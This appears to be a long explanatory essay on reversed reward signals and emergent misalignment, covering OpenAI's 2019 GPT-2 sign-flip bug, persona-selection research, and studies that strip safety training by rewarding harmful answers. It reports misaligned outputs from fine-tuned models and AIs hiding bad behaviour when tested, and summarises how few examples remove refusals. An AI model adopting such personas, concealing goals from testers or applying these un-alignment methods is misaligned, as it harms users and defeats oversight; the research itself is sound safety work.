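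The argument that the lowest-scoring output need not be harmful works best for runs without a KL penalty, which many developers of reasoning models have dropped. It also applies when a program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Every wrong answer, even a blank page, then gets the same lowest score, so flipping the sign gives the model no reason to prefer a harmful mistake to a harmless one. The argument is less reassuring when a reward model trained to recognize harm is used with a KL penalty. The lowest-scoring output may not be the worst thing imaginable, but it could still be quite harmful.

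### Switching it off in time

The commenter who had seen reversed training fail also thought that developers would turn off a system that went wrong, as OpenAI had done, and that no system would learn fast enough to stop them. Anirandis quoted a similar comment from elsewhere, that a seriously flawed AGI design would most likely not work, or would misbehave so obviously that its developers would know not to release it.

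OpenAI's run is an awkward example of an early catch, because its developers were asleep while the model trained and found the problem only when training had finished. The delay did no harm because the model could only write text. Others in the debate expected overnight runs to continue, since computing time is too expensive to waste, and warned that the most serious risks might appear during training. One added that a reversed signal might also go uncaught in time if an important AI learned faster than expected, if the people in charge were grossly negligent, or if the system never went through a stage of being both misaligned and too weak to resist.

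Anirandis came to think that developers would probably notice a reversed goal before release, and began to worry more about later errors. Many deployed systems keep learning from new data, and Gwern, another LessWrong user, had given an example of how one could reverse. A programmer could change the meaning of a true-or-false setting in a database but forget to update every program that reads it, and a system that had worked well for months would start to pursue the opposite of its target. Such a reversal would affect a system that was already capable, perhaps when fewer people were checking it.

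A month after the original question, Anirandis asked whether a reversed AGI might pretend to be well-behaved during training and turn on people after release. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought not, because the skills needed for deception take time to train, so a system whose goal was reversed from the start would misbehave openly before it learned to hide anything. He made an exception for an AGI with separate modules for capabilities and goals, if developers added the goal after the capabilities, but he didn't expect anyone to build one that way. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* reports the same doubt about dividing future AI into an objective function and a model of the world, as well as his view that if misaligned AI did lead to extinction, deception would almost certainly be involved.

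Anirandis asked whether this reasoning would rule out deceptive AI altogether. It wouldn't, because it covers only flips that happen before a system learns to deceive, and a system can learn that later in training. Anirandis later noted that a reversal could stay hidden if it came well into training, when the system was already able to conceal it.

### What the estimates measure

The participants gave few figures, and these refer to different things.

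| Estimate | Event | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 in 1,000,000 | The AI kills everyone before anyone notices a fault | The AI starts out knowing nothing and trains on the negative of the intended goal |
| "Possible", with no figure | A sign error of this sort has its full effect | The AI is already very capable and takes literally a goal that programmers insert |
| About 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten | A catastrophe from such a bug | Before hearing that developers would switch the AI off |
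| About 1 in 30,000 | The same | After hearing it |

The lowest figure is conditional on the flip happening, whereas the higher ones seem to include the chance that it never happens. The two commenters therefore disagreed by more than the gap between their figures. The lowest figure is also about everyone being killed, although Anirandis had asked about something worse.

The skeptic would have gone below one in a million but distrusted very small probabilities in general. If a stranger claimed to be God and threatened to torture vast numbers of people unless paid five dollars, the skeptic would also put the chance that this was true at about one in a million, and would still not pay. Philosophers call such a threat Pascal's mugging. The commenter who gave the higher figures answered that the worry about bugs had a concrete basis, because one had already flipped the reward of an important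 system at a major AI company, and that future care might reduce the chance by only a factor of ten or so. That is a good reason to expect more flips, but much weaker evidence that a reversed system would become capable or escape notice, the points the skeptic disputed.

The worried commenter thought that raising awareness of such bugs would take little effort and be worthwhile, but the skeptic thought that warning machine-learning researchers about them would mainly make concerns about AI seem crazy, and that this harm would outweigh the benefit even if the risk were 1 in 30,000.

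The skeptic's figure is below Tomasik's illustrative one-in-a-million threshold for giving an AI the goal of opposing suffering, and the other figures are above it. But none of the commenters based their figures on data, so the comparison isn't enough to decide whether to give an AI that goal.

### Models that know a great deal before any reward

The estimate of under one in a million is for an AI that starts from nothing. Today's language models are trained on much of the web before they receive any reward, so the blank-slate argument doesn't apply to reversed rewards in the later stages of training. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time can already write them, and training only has to make them more common. The argument still applies to pretraining and to abilities that a model gains mainly from rewards. For example, rewarding a model for wrong answers in mathematics does little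 to make it better at mathematics.

These models don't quite fit the skeptic's other case either, in which programmers insert a goal into a finished mind. The knowledge does come first, but the reward changes the model gradually over many updates, and developers can check its answers along the way. The argument that they would catch the problem therefore still holds, but only if someone checks, because a reversed language model might stay fluent and capable for the whole run, unlike the reversed program in the maze, which stays incompetent whether or not anyone is watching.

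The argument that everything else would have to be right for a reversed signal to cause harm holds only for the very worst outcomes. A reward that roughly separates good answers from bad ones, once reversed, is enough to train a model to give harmful advice, even if it doesn't capture human values exactly.

Shah's point about deception is much weaker if pretraining is taken into account, because pretraining can teach a model a good deal about lying before it receives any reward. But a reversed reward also discourages concealment, because it gives high scores to bad answers. A model that hid its bad behavior behind good answers would score poorly, and training would push it to misbehave openly. This protection lasts only as long as training, and it wouldn't help with a capable agent whose internal goal had changed sign, since that agent could behave well whenever it suspected a test. One LessWrong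 commenter joked that a headline saying AGI "seems to 'self-align'" whatever the sign of its goal would be very bad news.

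## The view that training selects a character, good or bad

A language model might turn harmful without any change to the plus or minus sign in front of a goal, which Yudkowsky and the LessWrong skeptics argued about. To predict text from the web, a model has to learn how nurses, swindlers and fictional robots talk. Later training makes it answer as one kind of character, a helpful assistant. If that training contains the wrong examples, the model might start to answer as a different character it already knows. A few thousand bad examples could then change its behavior on subjects the examples don't cover, because the model wouldn't have to learn malice from scratch.

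### One assistant among many characters

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, give the fullest statement of this view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They compare a pretrained model to an author. To continue a story in which David secretly wants the job that his former colleague Linda is applying for, the model needs some representation of what David wants. They call the characters a model can write in this way personas, and they think later training mostly refines one of them, the Assistant.

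On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues mention a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century. The same reasoning applies to harmful examples. If $P(c)$ is the weight a model gives to character $c$ before fine-tuning, then its weight after $n$ examples is roughly

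$$P(c\mid\text{examples})\ \propto\ P(c)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(y_i\mid x_i,c)$$

where $P(y_i\mid x_i,c)$ is the probability that this character would give answer $y_i$ to request $x_i$. Suppose the model starts with 98% of the weight on a careful programmer, 1.9% on a careless one and 0.1% on a saboteur. Suppose also that, when someone makes an ordinary request, these characters write insecure code 5%, 50% and 95% of the time.

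| Insecure examples in training | Careful programmer | Careless programmer | Saboteur |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 82% | 16% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 43% | 57% |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 3% | 97% |

Ten examples are enough to make the saboteur the best explanation. But if the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters would probably have written it, and their weights would hardly change. Real training doesn't follow this formula exactly. Marks and colleagues think the strict version, in which fine-tuning only reweights characters, is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

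An earlier conjecture was closer to Yudkowsky's worry about opposites. In 2023 Cleo Nardo, a LessWrong writer, suggested that training a chatbot to have a good trait makes the exact opposite trait easier to bring out. Nardo called this the "Waluigi effect", after Luigi's villainous double in Nintendo's games. Stories often pair a hero with a villain, and a model that can already describe a character in detail needs little extra information to describe its reverse. The conjecture rested mostly on reasoning and anecdotes about chatbots, and the controlled experiments came later.

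### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

The main experiment began as a study of something else and first appeared as a preprint in February 2025. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes it and the follow-up tests. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no comment or explanation. None of the requests mentioned security. As expected, the fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding requests.

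The researchers also asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second AI model scored the answers for harm and coherence. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans, and one advised a user who was fed up with a husband to consider having him killed. The fine-tuned model also did worse than the comparison models on tests of whether it made ethical choices and avoided repeating common falsehoods. Because the researchers chose questions likely to reveal a problem, the 20% is not an estimate of how often an ordinary user would get such an answer.

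Two comparison models help explain the result. One was trained on secure code, and the other on the same insecure code but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. Neither became similarly misaligned. The second comparison is the more informative, since the model learned to write the same flawed code and only the apparent reason for it had changed. Betley and colleagues concluded that the misalignment depends on the intention the training examples seem to show, which fits the calculation above. Developers have since used this finding in a safeguard called inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behavior during training.

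The third comparison model learned to comply with harmful requests but didn't show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code model usually still refused when someone openly asked for help with something harmful, yet it volunteered harmful advice to people who hadn't asked for any. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a model trained on risky financial advice, which showed no strong sign of misalignment on a standard test of harmful requests. A developer who checked only whether a model refuses such requests could miss the problem.

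The effect was nearly absent in weaker models, and the rate rose from about 20% in GPT-4o to about 50% in the more recent GPT-4.1. Other researchers found the effect in chat models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In most model families, the rate rose with size. The persona view can explain this if more capable models infer more about a character from each example. But more capable models may simply learn their training examples more thoroughly.

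Betley and colleagues then fine-tuned a base model, which had only been pretrained. The model replied to everything with code, so they had to place their questions inside a programming task, and it gave misaligned answers at a high rate. They caution that this setting makes it hard to separate insecure code from broader misalignment. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the Waluigi conjecture, because nobody had trained this model to be good before the fine-tuning.

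The effect doesn't depend on code either. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Every set caused broad misalignment, and more of it than insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was about as susceptible as the ordinary one.

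The training signal is small only compared with pretraining. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in sets of 6,000, they saw mild misalignment once 75% of the code was insecure or 25% of the health advice was wrong. Someone who can corrupt only a few examples in a large dataset might therefore not cause misalignment this way.

### Turning a persona up and down

Wang and colleagues also looked inside GPT-4o for the characters that the persona view assumes. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features, each of which tends to be active on a recognizable kind of text. They compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad answers and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then added each feature's pattern to the model's internal activity and observed how its answers changed.

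The researchers named the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. When they turned it up in the original GPT-4o, which had not been trained on the bad examples, the model gave misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Turning it down in the misaligned models reduced the misalignment. In both cases they limited the adjustment so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. Reasoning models they had rewarded for bad answers sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

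Changing the feature changed the behavior, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. The result also suggests why training would make such a feature more active. A model that answers as a disreputable character is more likely to give the bad answers in the training data, so training can reduce the loss by moving the model toward that character, and the model picks up the character's other habits too.

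But several of the ten most influential features related to sarcasm rather than villains, including one that was active on long passages of joke advice. Turning up the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, whereas turning up a satire feature made it give false answers. Models trained on different subjects had different mixtures of active features, and none behaved exactly as one would predict from any single feature. Some of these models may be more like a person who gives terrible advice as a joke than one who wants to hurt somebody, although a user who believed the advice would be no safer.

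A German group, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), has since repeated the analysis on four openly available models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Training on bad medical, legal or security advice produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35%. It strengthened features for manipulation, sarcasm and role-play, and weakened those for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant. The group picked about 30 candidate features per model and found that strengthening about a fifth of them caused misalignment. The most effective one produced a rate of 62% in a model that had not been trained on the harmful advice. Features chosen at random from those the training had changed had almost no effect.

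If fine-tuning only brings out a character that already exists in the model, that character should be easy to suppress. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice, which is unrelated to insecure code, reduced misalignment to 0.5%.

Rao and colleagues give a reason for caution about such quick recoveries. They trained one model, Qwen2.5-14B, alternately on good and bad financial advice. About 40 good examples seemed to realign it, and it then resisted a second round of bad ones. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could make the recovered model misaligned again. They didn't rerun OpenAI's experiment, which used different data and a different model, but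 their result shows that an effect of answer length can be mistaken for a change of character.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

A model trained on bad medical advice could fit its training data by learning to give bad advice only about medicine, or about everything. Nothing in the data favors the broader lesson, and most people would expect the narrower one. In a survey registered before the results were known, experts failed to predict emergent misalignment.

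*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) showed that models can learn either the general solution or the narrow one. The general solution reached a lower loss on the training data. It was also more stable, meaning that small disturbances to what the model had learned degraded it less. Learning the narrow solution required adding a KL term to the loss, which can discourage changes on subjects unrelated to medicine.

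They also found that the general solution had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text. That suggests why training might favor it. A model that has read a great deal about good and bad people may already have an efficient way to represent bad conduct in general, but it would have to learn an extra condition to confine that conduct to medicine. Training responds to how easily the network can represent a lesson, so the narrow one can be harder to learn even though we can state it in a few words.

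Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a way around this by training a model on risky financial advice while varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. They found no clear case of a run that learned the advice equally well but stayed better behaved elsewhere. In most of their experiments, misalignment rose as the training loss fell. Stopping early doesn't help much either, because in Betley's experiments the model was still improving at its coding task after misalignment began to appear.

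Given these results, a corrupted reward could do damage beyond the subject it covers. If the general solution is easier to learn, a fault in how a company scores medical answers could also affect what its model tells people about their marriages.

### Similarity, forgetting and fictional villains

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that talk of evil personas has gone too far. They took 822 questions that a model could plausibly answer harmfully and measured how close each was to the training data in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, questions closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best-performing layer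 of each network, so the correlation for individual questions is probably weaker.

Li and colleagues then compared these models with ones they had not fine-tuned but had instructed to be evil. The instructed models showed no consistent relation between distance and harm. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning doesn't switch a model to a general evil persona. That seems right if a persona has to be equally active everywhere. But an instruction to be evil is meant to apply to every question, while fine-tuning may teach a model to adopt a persona mainly in settings like those it was trained in. Betley and colleagues had already found that their insecure-code models misbehaved more when they had to answer in the form of code.

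Two other tests by Li's group pose a more serious problem for the persona view. When they rewrote bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by about half on average. They also tested whether all misaligned models share one internal direction, as Soligo's 2025 study had suggested and as Yudkowsky's "central good-evil discriminator" would imply. Models trained on medical and financial advice had learned similar directions, but the direction from insecure code was almost unrelated to either. Removing a medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised it to 15.3%, which suggests that, at least in this model, no single direction controlled whether it behaved well or badly.

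Fine-tuning might also erase some of a model's earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and one of their results supports it. They trained models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused the most misalignment, but even the most popular ones caused some. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, though, because base models and other models without safety training also become misaligned.

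According to another reading, the model infers from its examples what role its trainers want, and this new role competes with the old one whenever the model answers. That would explain why the same question gets a helpful answer on one try and a vicious one on the next. This view differs only slightly from the persona view, since both rely on inference from examples, but it affects what we should expect from a misaligned model. If the model is following an inferred instruction, clearer instructions may be enough to stop the bad behavior, as in the experiment where users asked for the insecure code.

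Some of the behavior looks like imitation of fiction. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model gave making paperclips as the goal, which nothing in its later training would have rewarded. Marks and colleagues think it drew on stories about AI takeovers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a direct test in which researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. More text about badly behaved AI made the models choose harmful actions more often, and more text about well-behaved AI had the opposite effect.

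Stories about villains aren't enough to produce emergent misalignment, though. Vetter's group searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features and found many tales of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but it did after the researchers had an AI turn the same material into requests and answers. A model may learn a villain's character from stories, but changing how the assistant behaves seems to require examples of the assistant acting like a villain.

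### Characters that don't hold together

Misaligned models often behave inconsistently and don't admit to behaving badly, whereas a person with a settled bad character would presumably behave badly in a fairly consistent way and, if honest, admit it. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained separate versions of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. They showed each version a description of an aligned AI and one of a misaligned AI, and asked which it resembled more.

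| Training data | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten tries | Picked the misaligned description |
|---|---:|---:|
| Financial, medical or extreme-sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The versions trained on legal and security advice were among the most harmful, yet they always identified with the well-behaved AI. When the insecure-code version had to pick out its own answer from a pair, it chose correctly 97% of the time if its answer was harmless but only 14% of the time if it was harmful. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports a similar but milder split. On a scale from 0 to 1, models trained on false trivia rated their own misalignment at 0.90 and those trained on insecure code at 0.39, compared with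 0.04 for untouched models.

Weckauff and colleagues suggest that training may strengthen the traits behind harmful behavior without changing those behind a model's description of itself. A preliminary look at the internal activity supports this, since the directions for the two sets of traits were almost unrelated. The harm was also inconsistent, as every version looked considerably worse when judged by the most harmful of its ten answers than by a single one.

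The irregularity might mean that the models have partly lost the ability to keep characters apart. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked models to answer questionnaires in various roles. After harmful training, the models chose extreme ratings more often, and their answers varied more when they repeated a role. In one large model, the internal differences between roles had also become simpler. Costa and Vicente present this loss as one aspect of emergent misalignment, so the models could also have a harmful persona.

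The simple calculation with three programmers also fails here. It would leave almost no weight on the careful programmer after 6,000 insecure examples, but 80% of GPT-4o's answers to the test questions were not misaligned. The persona view is useful for predicting which examples will do harm and in what direction, but much less useful for predicting how often the harm will appear.

### Why malice would be worse than indifference

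The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, has made personas the focus of its experiments. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* explains that some alignment failures are worse than others. The group would rather a misaligned AI be indifferent to people than malicious, much as Yudkowsky fears a paperclip maximizer less than a reversed AGI. It is most concerned about sadism, spite and other traits that motivate an agent to cause harm. Powerful people with such traits have caused great suffering, and a powerful AI with them could bring about something worse than the loss of everything valuable.

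The route to disaster differs, however, from the one Yudkowsky and Tomasik describe. A model could develop a sadistic persona without an accurate description of human values or a flipped sign, because it can learn cruelty from the large amount people have written about it. Such a persona would probably be less thorough than an exact reversal of those values, but more likely to arise.

Current experiments don't show that any model has a motive to hurt people. The judges in these studies rate how harmful an answer is, and harmful advice can come from malice, sarcasm, imitation or a habit of giving wrong answers. To distinguish malice from the rest, researchers would need to test whether a model gives up other goals to hurt people, and whether it finds new ways to hurt them when the obvious one is unavailable.

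### Whether the values are inverted

Emergent misalignment fits the definition of inverted values in one respect. Fluent, capable models gave harmful answers to ordinary questions on subjects far from their training. The answers were not nonsense, and a loss of restraint alone would not explain harm that nobody had asked for.

In other respects, "inverted" is too strong a word. Even GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers only about half the time to questions chosen to elicit them, and the rate depended heavily on the format of the question. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, which a model with reversed values would have little reason to do. Betley and colleagues describe the harm as diffuse and "non-goal-directed", and found no sign of a plan connecting the bad answers. The models picked up a mixture of stock villainy and sarcasm, which is far from the precise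 opposite of what their developers wanted.

Weckauff's team uses the term "inverted persona" for a model that behaves harmfully but describes itself as aligned. Such a model need not have reversed values. For the models in these experiments, "partly corrupted" would be more accurate than "inverted". They learned by copying bad answers written for them, whereas a reversed reward would also punish every good answer they gave, including the refusals and sound advice that survived this training.

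## What a model becomes when its reward is reversed

In 2019, OpenAI accidentally reversed the reward for a language model it was training. Ziegler and colleagues were training a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books, 24 tokens at a time. In the sentiment version of the task, labelers read four continuations and picked the most positive and happy one. They had to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative and never choose it, even if its attitude was positive.

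Then a code reorganization introduced a bug, and the model learned to write only explicit text, even when the passage it had to continue was innocent. According to both the paper and OpenAI's announcement, the bug flipped two signs, and the second flip explains why the model stayed fluent.

### Two sign flips

For a single answer, the reward model's score and the KL penalty combine into one reward:

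$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Averaged over the policy's own answers, $R$ gives the first objective below, and sign errors can turn it into either of the other two:

$$\text{correct:}\quad \mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

$$\text{all of } R \text{ negated:}\quad -\mathbb{E}[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

$$\text{all of } R \text{ negated, KL sign restored:}\quad -\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

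Negating all of $R$ rewards the policy for low-scoring text and also gives it a bonus for text the reference model would hardly ever write. If the reference model gives some string of gibberish a probability of $10^{-300}$, a policy that always writes this string has a KL divergence of about 691 from the reference model, which earns a bonus of 69 points even with $\beta$ at 0.1. The team had scaled the reward model's scores to a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary text, so no difference in sentiment could outweigh this bonus, and the policy would end up writing gibberish.

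Once its sign is restored, the KL term again penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference model. Training still pushes the policy toward low-scoring text, but only text the reference model might plausibly write.

Ziegler and colleagues write that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text, but that the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. This account makes sense if "the reward" means the combined $R$. One flip negated all of $R$, the other negated the penalty inside it, and the penalty ended up with its original sign. If "the reward" meant only $r$, flipping both terms would have led to the second objective and to gibberish, but they describe a model that pursued negative sentiment while staying close to natural language.

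The paper describes two sign flips, whereas the popular retelling by Writer attributes the error to a single minus sign. A stray minus in front of $r$ alone would have led to the same final objective.

Negating the whole objective would probably have been easier to spot. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, practitioners watch the KL divergence during training, and a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. In OpenAI's faulty run, the objective still held the divergence down, so it could have looked normal.

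### What the reversed objective favors

We can work out exactly which policy is best under the third objective. For a single prompt, the policy maximizes

$$J(\pi)=-\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{-r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator isn't yet a set of probabilities, because it doesn't add up to one. Dividing it by its total, $Z_-$, turns it into a policy:

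$$\pi^{-}(y)=\frac{1}{Z_-}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{-r(y)/\beta},\qquad J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi^{-}\big]+\beta\log Z_-$$

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative. $J$ is therefore highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^-$, which is the same as the optimum for correct training except that the sign of the reward is reversed.

Suppose the reference model writes friendly continuations 50% of the time, with a reward of 1; neutral ones 49% of the time, with a reward of 0; and explicit ones 1% of the time, with a reward of −4.

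| Continuation | Reference model | Reward | Correct sign, $\beta=1$ | Reversed, $\beta=1$ | Reversed, $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Friendly | 50% | 1 | 73.5% | 15.1% | 0.2% |
| Neutral | 49% | 0 | 26.5% | 40.2% | 1.6% |
| Explicit | 1% | −4 | 0.01% | 44.8% | 98.2% |

A behavior the reference model showed once in a hundred tries becomes nearly all it does, without any loss of fluency. Real training runs fall somewhat short of this. Ziegler and colleagues compared their correctly trained policies with the exact optimum in a test where they knew the true reward. They found a significant gap after two million continuations, and more training closed most of it.

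The formula also suggests why the model wrote only explicit text, even though the task was about sentiment and text can be gloomy in many ways. If sad continuations earn −2 and make up 20% of the reference model's output, compared with 1% for explicit ones, the reversed policy writes sad text 2.7 times as often as explicit text when $\beta$ is 1. At 0.5, explicit text is 2.7 times as common as sad text, and at 0.25 it is about 150 times as common. As the penalty weakens, the output becomes almost entirely the worst-rated kind of text, which is why the reversed model wrote what the labelers' strictest rule prohibited.

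For the sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues normally adjusted $\beta$ during training to keep the KL divergence near 10. If a share $p$ of the reference model's output is explicit, a policy can write only explicit text with a KL divergence of $\log(1/p)$, which stays within 10 even when $p$ is as low as one in 22,000. If the faulty run had the same limit, the penalty could keep the text grammatical while doing little to prevent it from becoming explicit.

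Of the four outcomes, this one comes closest to inverted values, since the text was fluent and nobody had asked for it. But the model had reversed only one preference within one task, continuing stories a sentence or so at a time, and nobody reported testing it on anything else. Whether it would also have given people dangerous advice is unknown, and a GPT-2 model in 2019 could give little useful advice even with its reward intact.

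### More to reverse in a safer model

The factor $e^{-r/\beta}$ grows with the penalty for a bad answer. If explicit text in the example earned −2 instead of −4, its share after a reversal with $\beta = 1$ would be about 10% instead of 45%. A reward that penalizes harm more heavily therefore does more damage when reversed, which is a small mathematical version of Yudkowsky's worry about neighboring designs.

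Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) made this argument about safety training in *Emulated Disalignment*. They wrote down the same reversed optimum and warned that the more effort developers put into making a model safe, the more harm an adversary could do by reversing it. In tests on four families of open models, such a reversal roughly doubled how often the pretrained models gave harmful answers. Their experiments controlling the strength of safety training also supported the warning.

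On one set of harmless queries, the reversal raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from between 5% and 8% to about 23%, depending on which automatic classifier judged them. This bears directly on inversion, because a model that had only lost its restraints shouldn't give harmful answers to harmless queries. However, the models were also instructed to behave badly, both before and after the reversal. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a reversal can amplify bad behavior on harmless queries, but it doesn't show whether a reversal alone would have produced it.

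### Rewarding harmful answers on purpose

More recent experiments changed the reward itself. In *HarmRLVR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to undo the safety training of five open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They gave the models 64 harmful requests, with no example answers, and rewarded them for complying. They then tested the models on 820 harmful requests from two other collections and had another AI model rate each answer for harm from 1 to 5. Averaged over the five models, the share of answers rated 5 rose from 8.9% to 96.0%. One model had received no dedicated safety training, and 29% of its answers were rated 5 before the experiment, so the other four started with a lower average.

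The models trained on reversed rewards kept their general abilities, with average accuracy on standard classification and arithmetic tests going from 82.0% to 83.3%. Models trained to imitate harmful answers were slightly less harmful and slightly less accurate, with 85.1% of their answers getting the top harm rating and an accuracy of 78.5%. They also tended to keep warnings and disclaimers, whereas the models trained on rewards answered harmful requests as if they were routine questions.

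A KL penalty gave little protection. When Liu and colleagues kept it during training, one model still gave the most harmful kind of answer 87% or 94% of the time, depending on how the penalty entered the calculation. The behavior also changed without much drift from the original model. On harmful requests, the divergence was only 0.03 after training on rewards, compared with 0.18 after imitation.

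In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained 15 open models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters each, on just one request. This removed most of the models' safety behavior while largely preserving their abilities. The request was for a relatively mild kind of harm, but the models also became more willing to help with unrelated kinds. On a test covering 44 categories, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B went from complying with 13% of harmful requests to 93%. Microsoft, where the team works, pointed out that companies commonly use the same technique to make models behave better, and that only the reward had changed.

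Both teams describe their results as reversing or inverting safety alignment. That is accurate for refusals, but neither team reversed everything that safety and helpfulness training normally reward.

| Type of request | A normal reward favors | A fully reversed reward favors | The reward in these experiments favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A sound answer | A useless, wrong or harmful answer | Nothing, since training left these out |
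| Harmful | A refusal | A harmful answer | A harmful answer that does what the user asked |

A model trained this way still tries to give users what they want. Both studies measured how often the model complied with harmful requests, and neither tested whether it had aims of its own. The tests of general ability give some indirect evidence, because a model trying to harm its users should also do badly on ordinary questions. After training on the single request, GPT-OSS-20B's score on a test of avoiding common falsehoods fell only from 0.55 to 0.53, whereas Betley and colleagues' insecure-code model had become noticeably worse at avoiding falsehoods. The models in these two studies were therefore unrestrained, like the comparison model that Betley's team trained to comply with harmful requests, and there is no good evidence that their values were inverted.

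Russinovich and colleagues also checked whether the training had changed how a model judges harm. They asked a Gemma model to rate 100 requests from 0 (harmless) to 9 (extremely harmful). Its average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96, and it rated 93 of the 100 requests lower than before. The model seems to have become worse at recognizing harm, or at least less willing to call requests harmful. This is more than a change in surface behavior, but it suggests that the model's values weren't inverted, since a model that sought out harm would need to recognize it at least as well as before.

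A safety-trained version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, responded differently. After training on sexual content alone, it produced harmful images for nearly 90% of sexual prompts, up from 56%, but violent and disturbing images increased less, and less consistently. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that a language model's refusals work somewhat like a switch, and that turning it off exposes abilities the model already gained in pretraining. An image generator may lack some of the harmful concepts and have to learn them. If they are right, these rewards taught the language models little that was new.

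### Parts of a trained character survive

Companies now train models to follow a written description of their character, sometimes called a constitution, which might make a reversal harder. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this on GPT-OSS-20B in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They first trained the model on constitutions with rules about avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They also added two arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for America, because the original model had neither and changes would be easy to measure.

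The researchers then rewarded the model for harmful answers to requests written in a particular disguise, and penalized it for answering undisguised harmful requests. The original model's rate of seriously harmful answers to disguised requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The models with a trained character had reached 60% by then, and about the same level as the original by step 120. When the researchers kept rewarding adherence to the constitution in other parts of the training, the rate still rose to 65%. Leaving the rule about harm out of the constitution made little difference to the delay, so that rule wasn't the cause.

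The damage was uneven, however. The preference for America often weakened, but the models with a trained character lied hardly any more than before on a test of honesty. A second experiment rewarded cheating on programming tasks. These models learned to cheat there, but they still cheated less than the original model on written tasks of a different kind. A general reversal of values should have affected all of these behaviors.

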